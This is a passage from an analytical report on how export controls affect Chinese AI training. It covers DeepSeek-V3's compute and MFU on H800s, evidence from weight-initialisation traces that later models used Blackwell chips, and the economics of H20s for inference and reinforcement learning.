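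6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak of about 989 TFLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues report two higher MFUs for the same training speed. The three figures differ only in which operations are counted.

| What the figure counts | Operations per token | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
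| 6 operations per active parameter | 222 billion | 343 | 35% |
| The same, plus attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 385 | 38.9% |
| The same, plus attention to later tokens | About 280 billion | 432 | 43.7% |

The middle figure is the best measure of useful work. The first leaves out the arithmetic that attention does to compare tokens. The last includes comparisons with later tokens, which some training software counts by convention even though a language model can't use them to predict the next word.

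Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the reported hours almost exactly. That leaves practically no time for failures, or for the smaller batches early in the run, which keep chips idle for longer. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a cluster of this size would be interrupted about once a day. DeepSeek may have calculated the hours from the steady training speed instead of recording how long the job occupied the cluster. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does say that DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of unstable training.

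V3's MFU is also less impressive than a comparison with Llama 3 suggests. Meta reached 41 per cent with Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Both models' percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak, but V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where an H800 has a peak of nearly 2,000 TFLOP/s. V3 used less than 20 per cent of that peak. Llama 3, training in 16 bits, got about 400 TFLOP/s out of each H100, slightly more than the 385 V3 got out of each H800.

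The gap between V3's training speed and the 8-bit peak has several possible causes. DeepSeek kept some operations in 16 bits, spent time converting numbers between formats, split the arithmetic among many small experts and reserved 20 multiprocessors for communication. A mixture-of-experts model would have most of these losses on H100s too. DeepSeek reports no H100 run of V3, so the share of the gap due to slow NVLink is unknown.

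### What DeepSeek asks of chip makers

Both papers on V3 list hardware problems that DeepSeek met and suggest changes for future chips. These are the main ones that bear on training:

| Problem | Effect on DeepSeek | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's multiprocessors handle communication | Up to 20 of 132 do no matrix arithmetic | A separate communication processor and a common interface for NVLink and InfiniBand |
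| Tensor Cores keep too few bits when adding 8-bit products | Software has to move running totals to other circuits | 32-bit or adjustable precision |
| Tensor Cores cannot scale small groups of numbers | More transfers between circuits | Built-in scaling, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips have |
| Chips have no circuits for compressing messages | DeepSeek dropped a promising compact format because conversion added 50 to 100 per cent overhead | Compression in the chip or the network |
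| Some calculation errors go undetected | They can damage a model without stopping the run | Stronger error checks and diagnostic tools |

The H100 has these problems too, because it shares the H800's basic architecture. The H800's disadvantage relative to the H100 is its slower NVLink, which DeepSeek had largely worked around by dividing the model across GPUs in a way that relied less on it.

Zhao and colleagues also ask manufacturers for faster Ethernet switches that choose routes according to traffic. InfiniBand is expensive, and its switches usually have only 64 ports, compared with 128 for Ethernet. But a small message between distant nodes took 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 5.6 over the kind of Ethernet they tested, and Ethernet's standard routing method often sends several large transfers down the same link.

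Faster links would help DeepSeek more when it runs the finished model for users. Each new token depends on the one before, so a user has to wait for every exchange between experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for each user with 50 GB/s links. With 900 GB/s links, as in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, that maximum rises to about 1,200, assuming computation keeps pace.

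DeepSeek has since put a number on how much link speed a mixture-of-experts model needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) starts from the work that one expert does for one token. With a model width of h and an expert width of d, the expert performs 6hd operations, and the chips exchange 3h bytes. Communication can therefore stay hidden as long as:

Computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

For the larger V4 model, each GB/s of link speed can therefore hide the communication for 6.1 TFLOP/s of computing. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends that designers aim for this balance instead of increasing bandwidth "unconditionally".

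V3's experts have a width of 2,048, so the same formula gives 4.1 TFLOP/s per GB/s. If two experts share each copy that crosses InfiniBand, as in the example above, it gives 8.2. The 50 GB/s network could then keep up with about 410 TFLOP/s of expert arithmetic. That is far below the H800's 8-bit peak, but slightly above the 385 TFLOP/s that V3's chips averaged. The formula also leaves out attention, which gives the chips more work to do while data are in transit.

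## What do the models trained on H800s show, and what do they leave untested?

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer can work around slow links inside a node. It provides almost no evidence about slow arithmetic, the H20's weakness, because an H800 does the calculations for AI training as fast as an H100.

### What the V3 run tested

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 beat all other open models and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. It scored 88.5 on MMLU and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but fell behind both closed models on factual questions in English. DeepSeek was able to train a competitive model despite the H800's slow NVLink.

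The benchmarks can't show how much time the slow links added to training. If H100s had run the same training 20 per cent faster, pre-training would have taken 45 days instead of 54 and produced an equally good model.

DeepSeek also designed V3 around its chips. A developer who wanted a dense model, or whose existing software relied on tensor parallelism, would probably lose more than DeepSeek did, perhaps the 10 to 18 per cent calculated earlier for dense models.

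### How far V3 was from the largest runs

V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate for any model was about 150 times as much, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Newer models may have used more.

The table also includes DeepSeek's two V4 models of 2026, with parameter and token counts from *DeepSeek-V4*. The last column gives the number of H800s that could do each model's training arithmetic in 90 days at the speed V3's chips reached. For V4, this number indicates only the size of the training run, since DeepSeek may have used other chips.

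| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H800s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 940 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | | | 5 × 10²⁶ | 187,000 |

A cluster of 187,000 H800s would have problems that DeepSeek hardly encountered with 2,048. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, failures would interrupt training every 16 minutes on the larger cluster, compared with about once a day on the cluster that trained V3.

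Each chip would also have much less work per step. V3 was trained on batches of 63 million tokens, or about 31,000 per chip. Researchers have proposed two rates at which batch size could grow with training compute. At the faster rate, the cube root of compute, a run 150 times as large could use batches of about 335 million tokens. Divided among 187,000 chips, that is about 1,800 tokens each.

H100s would have this problem too, but it might affect H800s more. DeepSeek's way of avoiding tensor parallelism works well when every chip has plenty of tokens to process. With few tokens per chip, a developer would be more likely to split layers among chips, which would make NVLink speed matter again. The loss may still be modest, because larger models are usually wider. Nobody has published a run on H800s large enough to check.

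V4 gives some idea of how the problems change at three times V3's size. In tests of V4's mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek found that communication took less time in total than computation, so software could in principle hide all of it. DeepSeek also halved part of the traffic between copies of the model by sending the experts' gradients in 16 bits. It never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3, but V4's training error repeatedly jumped, and returning to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from recurring. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and changed how the model assigns tokens to experts. The jumps had nothing to do with slow links, but they show that a smooth run on 2,048 chips does not guarantee a smooth one at larger scale.

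### Other models on the same generation of chips

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in early 2025, on V3's base model, so R1 is not a second test of pre-training on H800s. Its additional training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and software adjusts its parameters to favour the better ones.

V3 left reinforcement learning on H800s almost untested, because post-training took only 0.2 per cent of its published hours. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on how fast the chips can generate text. When a few long answers take longer than the rest, the batches get small, and the chips have less to compute while they wait for data. DeepSeek's newer software for exchanging data between experts made such work up to 1.96 times as fast as an already well-optimised version, which suggests that communication had slowed it considerably.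 *DeepSeek-V4* reports this result for Nvidia and Huawei chips in general and doesn't give a separate figure for the H800.

Other Chinese companies have trained on chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H100 and H200. In November 2026, the small nonprofit Unemployment Labs published an analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, that found Hopper traces in earlier models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. But Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* points out that the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200. A Hopper trace alone therefore doesn't show that a company coped with slow links.

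### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed H800 rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the total, the extension to longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers train test models with and without a feature to see whether it helps, from its cost estimate. The excluded work presumably includes DeepSeek's trials of 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate also leaves out salaries. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) correctly describes it as the cost of training R1's base model, though it is easily mistaken for the cost of R1 itself.

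DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, and buying the chips would have cost far more than $5.6 million. At a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. Both figures can be right, because the buyer still has the chips after the run.

The dispute over how many chips DeepSeek owned involves the same confusion. Training V3 occupied 2,048 H800s for 54 days, but DeepSeek could have owned many more and used them for experiments or for serving customers. It also had the A100s in Fire-Flyer 2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* (December 2025) reports that the company probably had a stockpile of Hopper chips as well. A large fleet would not prove the training estimate false. Nor does a cheap final run mean that a company with only 2,048 chips could have developed V3, because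 it would also have needed chips for all the earlier experiments.

In any case, the dollar figure is of little use for comparing H800s with H100s. That comparison would require the chip-hours needed to train the same model on H100s, and no such figure exists.

### What trained DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3?

By 2026 it was no longer clear that the best Chinese models were trained on weakened chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, found that developers rarely disclose their training hardware.

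DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* (The Daily Star, citing Reuters) reports that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei-led team later claimed to have post-trained the larger model on Ascend chips. Even if true, that would not show which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

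Two months before the release, a senior Trump administration official had made a more specific claim. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, according to a Reuters report that appeared as Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances.

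Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Within a week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Hamit wrote the next day that Moonshot had not publicly responded (2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

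The Information, citing six people, reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwells for its next major model. According to the report, dealers dismantled servers in Southeast Asian data centres after Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested them, then reassembled them in China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centres but would follow up on reports of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Even at $20,000 per chip, that is fewer than 700 chips, so these shipments alone could not have supplied a cluster of thousands.

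### Traces in the weights

Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence, which is based on how developers initialize a new model. Before training, the software fills the model's weights with random numbers, usually spreading the work over all of a chip's streaming multiprocessors, with 2,048 threads on each. An H100 or H800 has 132 multiprocessors and uses 270,336 threads, while a B200 or B300 has 148 and uses 303,104. The number of threads affects which random number goes into which weight, so the same seed gives a different pattern on an H100 or H800 than on a B200 or B300.

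Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few nearly untouched. The researchers recovered what was left of the original pattern and searched for a seed and a chip that would reproduce it. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips:

| Chip that matches | Models |
|---|---|
| B200 or B300 (148 multiprocessors) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200 or GB300 (152 multiprocessors) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

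Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says that in the physical tests, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. A rented GB200 system closely matched 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3. The researchers also tried the method on 24 models whose hardware is publicly known, and it was correct for all of them.

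The traces are strong evidence of which chips created the starting weights, but weaker evidence of which chips did the training, because a developer could initialise a model on one machine and train it on another. DeepSeek could have started V4-Flash on Nvidia chips and used Ascends later, which would reconcile the result for that model with Huawei's statement that Ascend chips did part of the work. Still, moving an entire pre-training run to different hardware straight after initialisation would be odd, and for V4-Pro and Kimi K3 the traces match what US officials had said.

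An AMD chip in an unusual configuration could leave the same pattern. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers excluded this for V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five. Soha reports that when the findings came out, the public code covered only five sets of weights, without V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all of the tests on physical chips. Unemployment Labs' founder, Will DePue, says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he does not name them.

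The traces can't show where the chips were or who owned them. Mahadik makes this point in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* and notes that some Chinese firms use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* found no law against renting the chips there, but it was published a few days before BIS issued its remote-access rule on 19 November.

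Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, but The Vanguard reports that the researchers are not confident in their chip counts. The estimate is plausible for V4-Pro. The table of run sizes implies that 3,600 H800s could have done its pre-training in three months, so a few thousand Blackwells would certainly have been enough.

The same calculation suggests that DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on older chips. It would have needed less than twice as many H800s as it used for V3, and five months on the original 2,048 would have been about enough. DeepSeek may have wanted Blackwells for speed, or because they run some kinds of attention more efficiently, as The Decoder suggests. It also needed computing time for experiments and reinforcement learning. But if V4 was trained on Blackwells, as the traces seem to show, it no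 longer provides evidence of what a company can do with weakened chips.

Blackwells have not spread to every Chinese developer. The newest models that Unemployment Labs examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had traces of Hopper chips. These models may become better evidence on weaker chips than V4 or K3, but only if the companies say which Hopper chips they used.

### Why a small lag proves little

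Chinese open models have come close to the best American ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Kimi K3 was second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents, when it came out. On another benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's own paper, however, reports that V4-Pro trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in some areas.

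It is tempting to conclude that the export controls cost these companies only a few months, and that their chips must therefore be good enough. A rough calculation shows how little a short lag can say about chips. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has used, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year (an assumption). Effective compute at the frontier then grows 15-fold a year. A company with the same methods but r times less compute lags by:

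Lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(15)

| Compute disadvantage (r) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 days |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 months |
| 150 | 22 months |

The first row covers how much slow NVLink might delay a developer who could not work around it. No benchmark can measure a lag of 25 days, because companies often hold back a finished model for longer than that. So even if we knew that a model had been trained on H800s and trailed the frontier by six months, we could not work out the effect of slow links with any precision.

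A disadvantage of 4 in the second row could come from weaker chips, fewer chips or less money. A company can make up for it with better methods. V3 outperforms the largest Llama 3 model with about one eleventh of the arithmetic per token. Most of that reduction came from the model's design, which Meta could also have used on H100s.

Distillation can shorten the lag further, because a developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of training that another company paid for. The practice is common, and DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 models into V3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable for Kimi K3, and the official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek had probably distilled American models too.

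The evidence for these claims is thin. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of proof, and Hamit notes that Fable came out only shortly before K3. Anthropic had earlier made a more concrete accusation, that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (again an assumption), the total would be about 7 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of the number V4-Pro trained on. Distillation on this scale could improve a model's coding or tool use, but it could not replace pre-training, so the developer would still need a large cluster.

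The third explanation is that the companies had better chips than the export rules were meant to allow. For V4 and K3, there is now more direct evidence for this than for distillation.

Benchmarks also don't measure whether a company has enough chips to serve its customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot quickly ran out of capacity to serve Kimi K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, although it recommended the model for clusters of as few as 64 H20s. A writer at the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. These leaders have a commercial interest in saying so, but they also have to divide the chips between training and serving customers.

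## Can chips with much less computing power be added up instead?

The H20 has the opposite weakness to the H800, because its arithmetic is slow but its memory and links are fast. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, compares the two chips, including the relative cost of a machine. The last column follows from the paper's figures.

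| | H20 | H800 | What H20s offer for the price of one H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed | 148 TFLOP/s | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 0.43 times as much |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB | 3.4 times as much |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.4 times as much |
| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 6.4 times as much |
| Relative cost | 1 | 2.85 | |

H20s are therefore a poor buy for work limited by arithmetic and a good one for work limited by memory speed. According to the IFP think-tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), arithmetic typically limits training, while memory speed usually limits running finished models.

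H20s have also become hard to buy. Although the chip is below the 2023 limits, BIS has required a licence to export it since April 2025, when it sent Nvidia a letter. In December 2025, IFP wrote that the US had approved only limited quantities and that Chinese regulators had banned imports.

### Training on slower chips

An H20's communication is easy to hide behind computation, so the chip may reach a higher MFU than an H100. If it reached 60 per cent, like the A100s in Fernandez and colleagues' tests, and the H100 stayed at 41 per cent, a buyer would need 4.6 H20s to match one H100, instead of 6.7. Each H100 delivered about 400 TFLOP/s when training Llama 3 in 16-bit arithmetic. Even with software so good that the H20s never waited for data, it would take 2.7 of them to match that.

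At Zhong and colleagues' prices, 6.7 H20s cost 2.3 times as much as one H800, and 4.6 H20s cost 1.6 times as much. These figures don't include electricity or buildings.

At equal MFU, about 13,700 H20s could replace the 2,048 H800s in a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and finish in the same 54 days. That number is manageable, since Meta used more chips for Llama 3. But a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 1.25 million H20s to finish in 90 days, and at Llama 3's failure rate per chip, failures would interrupt training every two and a half minutes.

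### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the best-known claim that a company has trained a leading model on H20s. The model is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture of experts with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active. The paper presents it as proof that better software can defeat export controls based on hardware thresholds. Its main evidence is the README file Tencent published with the code, which the paper says "explicitly states" that Tencent trained the model on H20s.

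In a copy of Tencent's user instructions kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the words "Tested on H20" introduce the hardware requirements for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning needs at least 32 GPUs. LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, needs at least 8. The instructions don't show which chips Tencent used for pre-training, and Tencent's *Hunyuan Large* model card on Hugging Face doesn't name a training chip either.

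Tencent's timing suggests that it did not use the published scripts for pre-training. LoRA on 8 GPUs takes about 35 seconds per iteration, with one example per GPU. If each example has 2,048 tokens, the longest length in the hardware test, each chip processes about 58 tokens per second. At that speed, processing a trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 2,200 H20s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, only about 670 H20s would be needed for full training on the same number of tokens in that time, even though full training takes more arithmetic than LoRA.

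Gupta and colleagues also checked the code for signs of which chips were used. The scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct link between GPUs that Nvidia reserves for datacentre products. These features rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code can't narrow down the chip further, so an A800 or H800 would fit as well as an H20.

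The paper also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, so the paper greatly understates how many H20s Tencent would have needed. Tencent may still have trained the model on H20s, since a company of its size could easily obtain 670 chips per trillion tokens. But the evidence supports only the claim that Tencent used H20s for fine-tuning, and a 32-chip job provides very little evidence about how a large cluster would perform.

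### Ant Group's mixture of chips

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report by the Ling Team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, gives better evidence. Ant trained Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters (28.8 billion active), on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. The training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

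Ant estimates that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on device D, the fastest of the five, and 5.08 million on a lower-specification system, which is 20 per cent less. It doesn't name the devices. The first four columns below give Ant's figures. The fifth divides price by peak speed, and the last shows the MFU each device would need, used alone, to match Ant's cost estimate (6.35 million yuan for D, 5.08 million for the others).

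| Device | Peak TFLOP/s | Memory | Yuan per hour | Price per unit of peak speed (D = 1) | MFU implied by the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 | 0.68 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 | 1.35 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 | 1.15 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 | 1 | 21% |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | 1.38 | 36% |

Device D's specifications match those of the H100 and H800, C's match those of the A100 and A800, and E's match those of the H20. A and B may be Chinese chips, but that is a guess. Ant lists the devices in order of availability, so E, apparently the H20, is the scarcest of the five. The report's title describes training "without premium GPUs", but D is on the list, so Ant may have used premium chips for part of the training.

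Only device A offers arithmetic at a lower price than D. If Ant's lower-specification system consisted mostly of A, the saving came from A's low price. If it consisted of the other devices, Ant must have got a much larger share of their peak speed than it got from D. That higher share is plausible for slow chips with fast memory. If Ant used E, 3.9 of those chips would have done the work of one D.

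Either way, the saving depends on what premium chips cost in China. Ant's price of 27.5 yuan an hour is about $3.80 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, almost twice the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800. At $2 an hour, a trillion tokens on D would cost about 3.3 million yuan, far less than on the cheaper chips at Ant's prices. The two options cost the same when D is 22 yuan an hour, or about $3. Zhong and colleagues' prices also suggest a smaller saving, because an H800 machine costs 2.85 times as much as an H20 machine in their table, while D costs 4.9 times as much as E in Ant's. The export controls probably raised the price of D by making such chips scarce, in which case part of Ant's saving is an effect of the controls.

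The estimate for D also assumes a fairly inefficient run. An MFU of 21 per cent is about 208 TFLOP/s per chip, while DeepSeek, working mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, got 343 TFLOP/s from each H800 by the same count. At DeepSeek's speed, the cost on D would fall to about 3.9 million yuan, even at Ant's high price. Ant's result shows that a developer can train a competitive model of this size on a mixture of mostly weaker chips, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so is cheaper.

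Mixing chips also caused a lot of work. Some platforms lacked operations that mixture-of-experts models need, such as the exchange of tokens between experts, or performed them differently. Small differences in rounding between devices built up over a long run until the results diverged noticeably. Ant had to move training jobs between clusters in different places, along with data and checkpoints that can reach petabytes. It also ran into overloaded experts and sudden jumps in the training error.

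One of Ant's remedies, EDiT, resembles DiLoCo but combines the groups' changes one layer at a time. The groups can synchronise after a fixed period instead of a fixed number of steps, so faster chips do more steps rather than wait for slower ones. The software leaves out any group whose changes look abnormal. Ant says EDiT raises training speed by up to 66 per cent, which would shorten training by about 40 per cent, but elsewhere Ant's report describes the 66 per cent as a reduction in time.

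Ant reports that Ling-Plus performs about as well as other open models of its size. But Ant doesn't seem to have stayed with weaker chips. Its newer Ling-3.1-flash is one of the six models in which Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Generating text is mostly reading memory

A finished language model writes one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but it does only about two operations with each of them. The number of steps per second is therefore at most:

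Steps per second = memory speed ÷ data read per step

A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits has 70 GB of weights. An H20, which reads memory at 4.0 TB/s, can read them all 57 times a second. An H100, at 3.35 TB/s, can do so 48 times, so the H20 is 19 per cent faster for a single user. On the H20, each step takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its slower arithmetic makes no difference.

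Both speeds are upper limits. *RPU* (2026) reports that H100s were measured using only 32 per cent of their peak memory speed when several of them generated text together. Starting each small calculation and waiting for the first data to arrive both take time.

Operators usually process requests in batches, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them for every request in the batch. A larger batch needs more arithmetic but no more time to read the weights, so at some point computing speed becomes the limit again. Liu (2026) calculates in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that the H20 can do about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the H100 about 590. Each request needs two operations per one-byte weight, so the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 requests and the H100 at about 295. The table shows the maximum output of one chip for the 70 GB model, counting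 only the weights.

| Requests in the batch | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,300 |
| 512 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

With very large batches, the H100 regains its full 6.7-fold advantage. But while requests share the weights, each one needs memory for its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. The chip has to read every cache in full at each step.

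Suppose each request has a cache of 1 GB. After loading the weights, a single H20 has room for 26 requests and a single H100 for 10. The H20 can generate about 1,080 tokens per second and the H100 about 420. In a server with eight chips, the weights take up a much smaller share of memory. Eight H20s have room for 698 requests, enough to make computing speed the limit, and can generate up to 16,900 tokens per second. Eight H100s have room for 570 and can generate up to 23,900. The H100 server is 1.4 times as fast, but at the price ratio Zhong and colleagues give for the H800, the H20 server produces twice as many tokens per dollar. These figures leave out communication and the arithmetic of attention, which would slow the H20 more when texts are long.

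Mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 even better. Each token uses few experts, but the tokens in a batch use different ones, so the chips still have to read most of the weights. Liu calculates that with 256 experts per layer and 8 chosen for each token, a batch of 64 uses about 87 per cent of them. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size then performs about 11 operations per byte read, compared with the 74 an H20 could do. Even when the H20's memory runs at 80 per cent of full speed, the model uses only 12 per cent of the chip's computing speed.

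For such a model on 16 H20s, memory size may be the first limit an operator reaches. Liu estimates that with tensor parallelism and texts of about 8,000 tokens, the chips have room for about 70 requests, because each chip must store the whole KV cache. If each chip handles attention only for its own requests, there is room for about 644. Tensor parallelism is 2.4 times as fast for a single user, however. Liu calculated these figures and has not yet tested them against a running system, although he measured the communication speeds on an H20 cluster.

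The H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing prompts. A chip can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, so it reads each weight once for thousands of tokens, and its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 4.7 seconds on one H20 and 0.7 seconds on one H100. Users who submit long documents and want short answers would notice the difference. An operator with both kinds of chip can process prompts on the H100s and generate answers on the H20s.

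Chinese companies use H20s to run large models. Liu cites a production DeepSeek-V3.2 service that runs on 16 of them. On Hugging Face, Tencent recommends the H20-3e, a version with more memory, for running its 295-billion-parameter model Hy3 on a single eight-chip server.

### Reinforcement learning mixes both kinds of work

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model's parameters. Zhong and colleagues say that memory speed limits the first stage and computing speed limits the second. Many developers run both stages in turn on the same chips, as StepFun did at first. StepFun found that this forces both stages to use the same type and number of chips, even though adding chips speeds up updates much more than generation.

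StreamRL runs generation and updates on separate machines, which can be in different data centres. With H20s for generation and H800s for updates, it achieved up to 1.33 times the throughput for the same cost. This gain is far smaller than the H20's 3.4-fold advantage in memory speed per unit of cost, partly because the updates still need the expensive H800s.

Generation is easy to divide because no answer depends on another. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own problems without exchanging data with the other groups. If one group fails, the others keep running, unlike in ordinary pre-training. An operator can also add a group during a run, but changing the number of chips that do the updates requires restarting the training software.

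Data traffic between the stages is light. Finished answers are just text with a few scores. The new weights must go back to the generating machines after each update, but sending 70 GB takes only 70 seconds even at 1 GB/s, the cap that BIS suggested in 2023 for links between groups of chips. Zhong and colleagues found that a model learned just as well from answers written by a version one update old, so both stages can keep running even during the transfer. *ReFlow* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly common.

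However, adding machines doesn't make a single long answer finish sooner. At 57 tokens per second, a 30,000-token answer takes almost nine minutes. Splitting the model across the chips in a node helps, but chips beyond that only increase the number of answers in progress. To keep long answers from delaying each round, StreamRL predicts which problems will need them and assigns those problems to separate groups of chips that run small batches from the start. H20s are at no disadvantage with these small batches, because memory speed determines how fast the answers are generated.

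How much this helps a buyer of H20s depends on how much of a model's training goes into generating text. That share was tiny for DeepSeek-V3, whose entire post-training took 0.2 per cent of its published chip-hours. Zhong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generation was taking up a growing share of the time in each round of reinforcement learning, because reasoning models write increasingly long answers.

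Their prices allow a rough estimate of when H20s alone would be enough. Compared with H800s, H20s cost about 2.3 times as much for work limited by arithmetic and 0.29 times as much for work limited by memory speed. If generation accounts for a share g of the cost on H800s, the cost on H20s is:

Relative cost = 2.3 × (1 − g) + 0.29 × g

This falls below 1 when g exceeds about two-thirds. If generation takes a smaller share than that, a developer would do better to buy H20s only for generation and keep faster chips for pre-training and updates.

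## Can Huawei's Ascend clusters match clusters of Nvidia chips?

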